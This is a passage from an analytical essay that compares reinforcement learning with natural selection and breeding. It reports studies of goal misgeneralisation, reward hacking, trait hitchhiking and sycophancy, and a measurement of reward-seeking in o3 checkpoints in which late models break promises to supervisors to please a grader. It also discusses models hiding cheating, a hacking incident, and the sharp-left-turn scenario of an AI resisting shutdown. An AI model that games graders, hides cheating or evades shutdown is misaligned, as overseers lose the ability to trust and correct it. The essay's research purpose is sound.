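This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. The designers had scored the right thing, but running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level.

The evolution analogy deserves some credit here because the prediction came first. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution as an example and warned that a trained system might pursue a goal that matches the intended one only during training. But anyone who had noticed that the training levels were ambiguous could have predicted the same result without the analogy. The remedy also supports Simplicia's view. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training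 levels, the network became much better at going for it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar mistake in a language model in 2022. They showed the model example dialogues in which it had to work out a sum. Every sum included unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. When given a sum with no unknown values, the model often still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?" It had picked up the habit of asking before answering, which always accompanied a correct sum in the examples.

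In larger systems, it is often harder to tell whether the score was right. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gave models puzzles that required finding a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After reinforcement learning, the models stopped looking for rules and listed which way each train went. The checking program accepted these lists because it tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for every train shown. As in CoinRun, the models learned something that earned reward but wasn't what the designers wanted. Here, though, the score itself was faulty, so this is also reward hacking.

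The first prediction has held in part. Networks learn stand-ins for what their designers intended, mainly where the training examples or the grader don't distinguish the two. The strong version of the argument, that a system's goals will bear no resemblance to its training target, goes well beyond these results.

### Whether reward is something a model wants

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known defence of the second prediction. Turner argued that networks trained by reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily or for its own sake. His main reason is what reward does in the update. In a basic form of the method, each weight *w* changes by

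Δ*w* = η × *R* × ∂log *p*(*a*)/∂*w*

where *p*(*a*) is the probability the model gave to the action it took, *R* is the reward and η is again the step size. *R* only sets how far the weights move towards making that action more likely, and nothing in the formula requires the network to know that *R* exists. Reward here plays the part that fitness plays in Sotala's moth example, recording how strongly the process favoured an action without telling the network to pursue the number.

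This correctly describes what the algorithm guarantees, but it doesn't settle which habits the algorithm will strengthen. One might be working out what the grader checks for and doing that. If a model sometimes reasons this way and scores better when it does, the algorithm makes it reason this way more often. Ajeya Cotra had warned in 2022 that models might come to care about whatever produces their reward, so both sides had stated their opposing predictions before researchers could test them.

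A reward-seeking model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. This is easily confused with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, illustrates the difference in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). In his example, a model notices that it could cheat by writing the expected test results directly into its program. If it decides not to because a grader would probably catch it, it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It has done what its designers wanted, but it might cheat when it expects nobody to check.

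### A test that separates the grader from the developer

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling a model that its grader likes something else doesn't show which goal it has, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed by training them further on invented documents.

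The documents were news articles, memos, academic papers and similar texts. For example, some described a grader at OpenAI that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while others described how OpenAI's leadership insists on single ones. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so that the model couldn't just copy the behaviour. The researchers also trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, in which either style worked equally well.

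The measure is the difference between the copies. If *f* is a feature such as double quotation marks, then

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the rival prefers the opposite − rate of *f* when the preferences are reversed

If one copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the models followed the leadership instead. For comparisons over time, the researchers replaced each rate with the logarithm of its odds, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. An increase from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1.

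Unless the documents set the grader's preferences against the users', a model could follow the grader's taste because it infers that users share it. A similar problem arose in early experiments with only one set of preferences. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law requires a certain style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support the law.

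### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, the six possible pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law), and the two directions of preference.

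Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the documents set against it. The gap between two of the other authorities changed comparatively little when the documents set them against each other, so the late model hadn't just become better at following whatever its documents described. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and sometimes absent on the other two.

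Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
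|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was the same in a second honesty test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Perhaps it already treated finished tasks as what graders reward, and the documents about honesty changed that. Some of the fall to 9% may also have come from the amount of text about keeping promises, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest.

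The models sometimes wrote down their reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example from a late checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

### Checking the measurement

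A measurement like this could pick up something other than reward-seeking, so Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, each copy favoured the authority it had been trained to please. But the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers thought this copy had learned its role least well of the three.

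A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For one feature of style, the average grader gap in gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply. The documents did not mention editing tests, so learning to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to their grader's preferences in general.

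These checks make it likely that the measurement detects something real. They don't show how common it is, since the rise during training was observed in one run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers also warn that they had to refine their documents a great deal before the method worked reliably. Finding nothing on a new model could therefore mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

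### A failed replication, and other evidence

That situation arose in December 2026, when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study during a training course and did not find the effect. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so anyone can compare them. Olmo may have gone through too little reinforcement learning to develop the effect, or training on different tasks may not encourage it.

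Training seems to make Olmo more aware of tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a large version of the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation. If the same is true of the versions vigji used, the null result suggests that a model can notice a grader without giving much weight to the grader's preferences.

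Anthropic found a mixture of the two in Claude Fable 5. Its report on the model, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes internal activity that reflects the model's awareness of a grader. When the researchers suppressed this activity in training environments, the model earned less reward and dropped some habits that graders encourage. Most of these habits were superficial matters of style and presentation, and suppressing the activity caused no serious misbehaviour. The activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

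Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and he thinks they were pursuing a high score, since nobody had rewarded them for hacking itself. His explanation of that one incident is plausible, but Olmo is a reason to doubt that every developer's models are now reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues do expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, because working out what a grader will reward scores well in many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to test that expectation.

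The prediction that trained models won't pursue reward has failed as a general rule. Turner's narrower claim, that they won't value reward for its own sake, remains untested. A model that seeks reward only to keep its developers from changing it would produce the same grader gap as one that wants a high score for its own sake, but the two could act differently once a high score no longer protected them from being changed. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that some people who saw o3's reasoning found it less worrying because they thought the model cared only about its reward in the current task, but the grader gap can't confirm that view.

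### A concept that early humans lacked

Soares's account of evolution already contains the most likely reason that models can come to pursue reward when people never came to pursue fitness. Selection can favour a way of thinking only if somebody thinks that way. No early human decided what to eat by considering how to spread their genes, so selection could not strengthen that way of thinking. A language model, however, has read about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Some o3 checkpoints even searched for the grading program and read it. When a model correctly guesses what will score well, training can reward the guess immediately.

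People have had the concept of fitness for only a few generations, which is hardly any time for selection to act on it, so those who understand fitness and still ignore it are weak evidence against this explanation. The critic who brought up sperm banks expected that if they stayed open for enough millennia, men would gradually be born with a strong urge to use them. So it may matter whether a learner gets the concept before or after most of its training.

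Researchers could test this by removing everything about graders and reinforcement learning from a model's pre-training text, much as Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI. They would then give the filtered model and an ordinary one the same reinforcement learning and compare their grader gaps. If the gap depends on the concept, the filtered model should start with a smaller one, though its gap might grow to match the ordinary model's once it had seen enough test files to infer the concept.

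## Natural selection and breeding as mathematics for reinforcement learning

Part of the comparison between reinforcement learning and natural selection is exact, although people who argue from human evolution usually make it only loosely. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the same equation describes how a model's behaviour changes in a training step. The equation explains how training can make a habit more common even though nobody rewards it.

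### The Price equation for a training step

In the version for language models, the population consists of possible answers to prompts instead of organisms, and each answer is weighted by the probability the model gives it. A trait is anything about an answer that one can score, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user.

Let *p* be an answer's probability before a training step and *s* its trait score. The model's trait level is the average score, *T* = Σ *p* × *s*. The step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor ω, which plays the part of relative fitness in biology. An ω of 1.4 means that the answer has become 40% more likely. The scores may also change, by Δ*s*, so

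Δ*T* = Σ *p* × ω × (*s* + Δ*s*) − Σ *p* × *s*

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is exactly 1. The terms without Δ*s* are therefore the average of ω × *s* minus the product of the two averages, which is the definition of a covariance. This gives the Price equation:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω × Δ*s*]

The covariance is called the selection term. It is positive if the answers that became more likely tended to have more of the trait.

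Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a mathematics problem, and two of them open by complimenting the user. The grader checks only the mathematics.

| Answer | Compliment (*s*) | Reweighting (ω) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.4 | 25% | 35% |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 25% | 22.5% |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 25% | 17.5% |

The average of ω × *s* is (1.4 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.6, and subtracting the original trait level of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.1. The share of answers with a compliment has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 because compliments happened to come with better mathematics, although nothing rewarded the compliments themselves.

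The other part of the equation, E[ω × Δ*s*], is the transmission term. In biology, it accounts for differences between offspring and their parents. The term is zero for a trait visible in the text, because a given answer contains the same compliment whichever version of the model wrote it. But a trait can also be a pattern of activity inside the network, and the same text may produce a different pattern after the weights change. If the step also raised every answer's score by 0.05, the transmission term would be 0.05 and the trait level would reach 0.65.

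### Habits that come along with the reward

Soubki and colleagues call this process trait hitchhiking. They first showed it in an artificial model simple enough to calculate exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and could also have a trait that the reward ignored. Training made the trait more common if it was found more often among good answers, and rarer if it was found more often among bad ones. A trait that no answer had could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

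They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D". The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and compared how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong one.

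Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Those trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, followed hardly any. This makes sense because the questions had four options, so a model that couldn't do the sum would be right 25% of the time by guessing and 50% of the time by following hints that were right half the time. The model was small and had to answer with a single letter, so it probably often couldn't do the sum.

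In this experiment, following hints helped the model get answers right during training, so it was not a pure hitchhiker. It is closer to the stand-in goals of the previous section than to the compliments in the example or the trait in the artificial model. The practical warning still applies, because training with a correct grader on a reasonable task produced a model that people could easily mislead.

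The equation tracked the change closely. The researchers added up the covariances from every training step, and in each condition the average total was within 0.033 of the sycophancy they measured directly, on a scale where following every hint would count as about 1. However, the experiment could not have refuted the equation, because for a trait with fixed scores the equation must hold for any change in the probabilities, including one made by altering the weights at random. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance.

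Another experiment is more informative because it measured how features correlated with correct answers before training began. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 features in a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, then trained the model on arithmetic word problems. Five features were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong ones, and five were unrelated to correctness. The researchers trained only the layers after the one containing the features, so that the transmission term was zero. Over 20 training steps, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less so. Most of this change happened within the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept rising. The initial correlation therefore indicated whether a feature would become more or less active, but not by how much.

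Charles Darwin had described the same effect in breeding, writing that a person who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". In reinforcement learning, this prediction has held in the small models researchers have tested. Soubki and colleagues also suggest that hitchhiking could be one cause of emergent misalignment, but their experiments don't test this.

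### From accounting to forecasting

Anyone who wants to use the Price equation to predict a training run has a problem, because ω is known only after the step. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. Forecasting requires a further assumption about which answers will become more likely. The obvious one is that an answer's probability rises in proportion to its reward, which gives

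Δ*T* ≈ η × Cov(*r*, *s*)

for each step, where *r* is the reward and η the step size. Unlike the Price equation, this can be wrong.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this mathematics in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Many developers train a model against a reward model, a separate network that scores the model's answers. Reward models often give high scores to long answers with many headings and lists, so developers edit them and must then run the training to learn whether the edit worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made eight edits that changed how much a reward model valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They sampled answers from the current model, computed the covariance between each feature and the change in score, and fixed their forecasts before any of the 54 training runs began.

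After two of the edits, answers grew until many hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both edits under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six edits, they correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes for which their forecast had been the same across six starting models. With a few fitted constants, the forecasts also explained 82% of the response in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. A rival method based on how much the reward model valued each feature separately explained only 50%, and it failed mainly on length. When an edit raised the value of headings, the long answers that tended to contain them also scored higher, so the model wrote longer answers.

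The researchers had less success in forecasting the harm, which they defined as the gap between the reward model's score and the judgement of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, their predicted ranking of the six edits by this gap was almost perfect, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. Three more realistic edits, which replaced the whole reward model with a better one, kept their order. A likely reason for the reversal is that a model's answers change as it trains, and the covariances change with them. When the researchers recomputed one covariance late in training in a follow-up experiment, it had doubled in some runs and changed sign in others.

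Generalisation to new prompts is harder still. In the artificial model, each prompt had its own row in the table, so training on one prompt didn't affect the others. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning from one answer also changes its answers to questions it has never seen. The Price equation includes these changes once somebody has measured them, but doesn't predict them. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, running right and collecting the coin had the same covariance with reward, so no calculation from those levels could have shown which one the network was learning.

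Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments. They are trying to build one through experiments that the mathematics of selection can't replace, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

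### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring how training pressures favour different traits. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

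Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If they all go to one kind of task, the model can practise tricks specific to that task up to 10,000 times. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 kinds of task, the model can practise each task-specific trick at most 100 times. But it can still use all 10,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader rewards, provided that what it learns on one task carries over to the others.

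An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, works out the argument in a simplified model. Each attempt either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which the share *p* of one of two types changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

where *R*₁ is the average reward of attempts of that type and *R*₀ that of the others. A rare habit spreads slowly at first, because *p* is small. It can also lose, if the model gets good at each task by direct means before the habit has had time to spread. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if there were more kinds of task. The number of environments needed followed a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

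These simulations can't test the prediction, because they assume much of what is in question. They assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that skill at it transfers between tasks at least as well as more direct skills do. They also assume that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about its grader, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general abilities of any kind, most of which developers want.

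The essay also proposes an experiment in which researchers would train a language model to reason about reward occasionally, choose tasks on which this helps, and then run reinforcement learning on one task or on many. If the prediction is right, the habit should be able to start out rarer and still take over when there are more tasks. This would be a good test because varied training could plausibly make the model better at many things without making it reason about reward more often.

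### Breeders, dogs and tame foxes

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because somebody chooses which behaviours it selects for. A breeder decides where the animals live and which of them reproduce, and a developer similarly chooses the training text, the tasks and the grader. On this view, dogs are a better guide than humans to what training will produce, since people bred dogs to get on with them, whereas nobody bred humans to want as many descendants as possible. Most dogs hardly ever attack anyone unprompted.

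This supplies the causal argument that was missing from Barnett's comparison of the golden retriever with the chimpanzee. The retriever is safer because generations of breeders preferred gentle dogs, whereas nobody selected chimpanzees for living with people. A developer can likewise reward gentleness in a model, so the comparison is a fair answer to anyone who treats the human case as the only precedent.

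But a breeder's criterion can leave out traits that matter. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders can select only for what they can observe under particular conditions, and no breeder has had to judge an animal that understood the selection process and could adjust its behavior accordingly. Even the critic who proposed the comparison isn't sure that a dog with superhuman intelligence would be safe; it might love its owners and still prefer to replace them with better ones.

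The best-known breeding experiment also shows several traits changing together. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues recount that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. Many people concluded that selecting for tameness produces a set of other changes, and that this explains why so many domestic animals look alike.

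Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes to Canadian fur farms, where people had bred them for decades, and found that spotted coats and some tameness existed there before Belyaev started. His experiment is therefore weak evidence that selecting for tameness created the other traits.

The criticism weakens the comparison with reinforcement learning much less. In the Price equation, selection works on traits that some members of the population already have, as it apparently did with the spotted foxes. The equation also doesn't require tameness and spots to have a common biological cause. In a small breeding group, the tamest foxes might happen to be spotted, and their spots would spread by chance. The covariance would be the same in either case, but only a causal link would make the result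 likely to recur in another group of foxes. So a developer who sees a trait spread along with the rewarded behavior in one training run should repeat the run before expecting the trait in the next model.

A breeder who dislikes floppy ears can select against them. Soubki and colleagues suggest doing the same in training by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × *s*

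Here *s* is the score for the unwanted trait and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires the developer to know about the trait and measure it well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model penalised for a detected cheat can learn to hide the cheating instead. Breeders do not have this problem with ears.

Developers can also select for good traits directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate an OpenAI study that had rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. After 100 steps of this training, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in fields the training had not covered. It also did better on other tests of alignment and was harder to push into a harmful role. The results were much weaker on the other models they tried. Samyani and Jozdien think their training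 examples may have been too poor for those models, or newer models may have had less room to improve. The prediction that developers, like breeders, can get the character they select for has partly held.

### Where gradient descent differs from both

Mathematically, natural selection and gradient descent are close relatives. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts with a population in which a trait θ varies and rewrites the selection term as

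Cov(*w*, θ) = slope × Var(θ)

where *w* is relative fitness and the slope measures how steeply it rises with the trait. Suppose the beak lengths of some birds have a variance of 4 mm², and relative fitness rises by 0.05 for every extra millimetre. If chicks resemble their parents, the average beak grows by 0.2 mm in a generation. Now let the population become more and more uniform. In the limit there is a single value of θ, and the slope fitted across many birds becomes the gradient at that value. Gradient descent multiplies this gradient by a step size, which takes the place of the variance.

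Frank presents this as a shared mathematical structure, not a hypothesis about the world, so it isn't evidence that networks turn out like animals. It does help show where evolution and training differ. A population without variation stops evolving, whereas a developer can make the step size as large as possible while keeping training stable.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Reinforcement learning with gradient descent |
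|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Survival and reproduction | The breeder's choice | The grader's score |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Varied answers from one model, and calculated changes to its weights |
| What carries the changes forward | The genes of many animals | The genes of many animals | One set of weights |

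The most important difference is that gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight, while mutations occur regardless of whether they help. For a small step of a given size, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. In a network with a billion weights, a random step typically has a cosine of about 1/√1,000,000,000, or roughly 1/30,000, in size, and half of such steps make the network worse. Evolution compensates by trying many variants at once over a very long time. Gradient descent can build a complicated mechanism much faster, which may be good or bad depending on what the grader rewards.

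Each training step also uses far more information than a generation of selection. An animal's death reveals little about which of its genes were at fault, and a genome is small compared with the text a language model reads. This difference is greatest in pre-training. Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because a long attempt may get only a single score.

The word "selection" can mislead people by suggesting that training picks at random from all the networks that would do well on the training examples. According to *Models Don't Get Reward*, gradient descent instead tends to end up in broad regions of fairly good parameter settings, and may never reach a network that does extremely well but has no good neighbours. So even if some dangerous network would score perfectly, training may not find it.

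Finally, a training run has no population of networks. The population in the Price equation consists of answers, which all come from the same weights and don't reproduce. Selection in the ordinary sense could still act on models from one generation to the next. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) analyses that case and specifies that models must inherit from earlier ones, differ from one another, and succeed or fail because of those differences. An AI company comes close to meeting these requirements when it trains several versions of a model, keeps the one that does best in testing and builds the next from it. The company is then breeding models, and whatever helps a model do well in those tests can spread, including an ability to recognise the tests.

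## Human evolution and sudden gains in ability

People also use human evolution to predict how quickly AI will improve. Humans of 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, but they lived by hunting and gathering. Their descendants have landed on the Moon, although there was almost no time for natural selection to adapt them to it. If training a network resembles natural selection, AI abilities might also improve suddenly.

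In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares combined this idea with the argument about fitness. He predicted that at some point an AI will become good at things far outside its training, and that its good behaviour will break down at the same time. He called this a "sharp left turn". The two parts of the prediction need separate tests, because an AI's abilities could jump while its good behaviour carries over, or its good behaviour could break down while its abilities grow slowly.

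### Why skill might outrun good behaviour

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that AI is easy to direct. Then one system masters subjects such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training. What it learned about forming accurate beliefs still works, but it starts trying to avoid being shut down.

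His explanation is that many kinds of training produce the same reasoning skills, because an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any task, but nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers intend. Staying switched on also helps with most goals, so a system that thinks clearly enough has a reason to drop a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

That last step assumes that training produced only a habit, which the system's other goals can override. If the system really wanted to accept correction, thinking more clearly would help it do so.

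### Culture as the cause of the human leap

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that humans' sudden gain in ability had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the genes it passes on change slowly. Humans began to use culture to pass on what they had learned.

Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small updates per second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on through culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate is very rough because it treats one brain update as roughly equal to one generation of selection, but the gap is large enough that big errors would not close it.

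An invented example shows why the leap needed no sudden improvement in brains. Suppose each generation discovers 100 facts and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. After many generations, the total approaches

100 / (1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0, each generation ends up knowing 100 facts. With *f* = 0.9 the total approaches 1,000, and with *f* = 0.99 it approaches 10,000. A modest improvement in teaching can multiply what a society knows, even if nobody learns faster.

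AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, and the model's weights keep what it learns, so learning isn't thrown away like this. The training text also already contains much of what people have discovered. Pope grants that developers train each new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a quarter as much as the newest. Reusing their training perfectly would therefore add little, whereas culture let humans keep an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost.

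Pope compares forecasting AI from human evolution to studying the exploding cars of a company that used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from those explosions. Soares had anticipated the objection that the human leap was just culture, but he listed it with several others and chose not to argue with them. Pope has the stronger argument on the causal test of an analogy, because he identifies what produced the human leap and explains why it is missing from AI.

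### What the reply leaves out

One reader of Pope's essay pointed out that human ability seems to have jumped at least twice, the second time once enough people with modern behaviour were living together. If different causes produced similar jumps, the jumps may reflect something general about intelligence.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope describes only part of what culture does. Besides passing ideas on, people have to tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. A chess program can improve by itself because the rules determine who won, but law, military strategy and philosophy have no such perfect test. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that released models couldn't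 build up knowledge this way to any significant degree, and that gaining the ability would take them far beyond existing knowledge. He expected the change to take longer than a single training run.

The recent proofs of open problems show that models can now go beyond existing knowledge in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about judgement in general, because a program can check a formal proof but not a legal strategy.

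AI that does AI research could be another change on the scale of culture. Pope accepts that it could produce fast growth, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, with more opportunity to run experiments as it happens. Soares says he didn't have self-improvement in mind, though he counts it as one way the leap could happen. If AI research does speed up dramatically, Soares's forecast of a leap will look better, but not because the human case was a good guide to the cause.

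### How fast abilities are growing

Progress had already sped up before AI was doing much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many test results, with data up to November 2025. The best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change around April 2024. That timing roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which suggests that people had found a better training method.

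A second acceleration may have followed. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that period falls after the change that Epoch AI found, so this would be a further doubling.

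*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

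### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The quotation marks around "leads" in Campbell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, are sensible, since Anthropic's own models rated the work and people supervised it.

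If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, because people also use Claude in the work they lead, or lower, because Claude's share takes time too. The rise in Claude's share from under 1% in six months is more striking than its level, if the ratings stayed consistent.

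Faster researchers also don't speed up progress by the same factor, since experiments still need computing power and time. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold boost to productivity, roughly ten times the boost it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the gap is smaller. Its guess is that people working five times as fast would be enough. If METR's later estimate is right, the lower figure looks more plausible.

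Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of abilities had risen steadily, and it credited one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been counting contributions that the lab hadn't considered significant in October. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

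The prediction of a leap has partly held. Progress has accelerated, probably in part because of AI's own work, but a doubling is far smaller than the 100,000-fold change in Pope's estimate for humans. The closest thing to a leap is the recent wave of solved problems in mathematics, but steady improvement could also look sudden once models became just good enough to solve problems of that difficulty.

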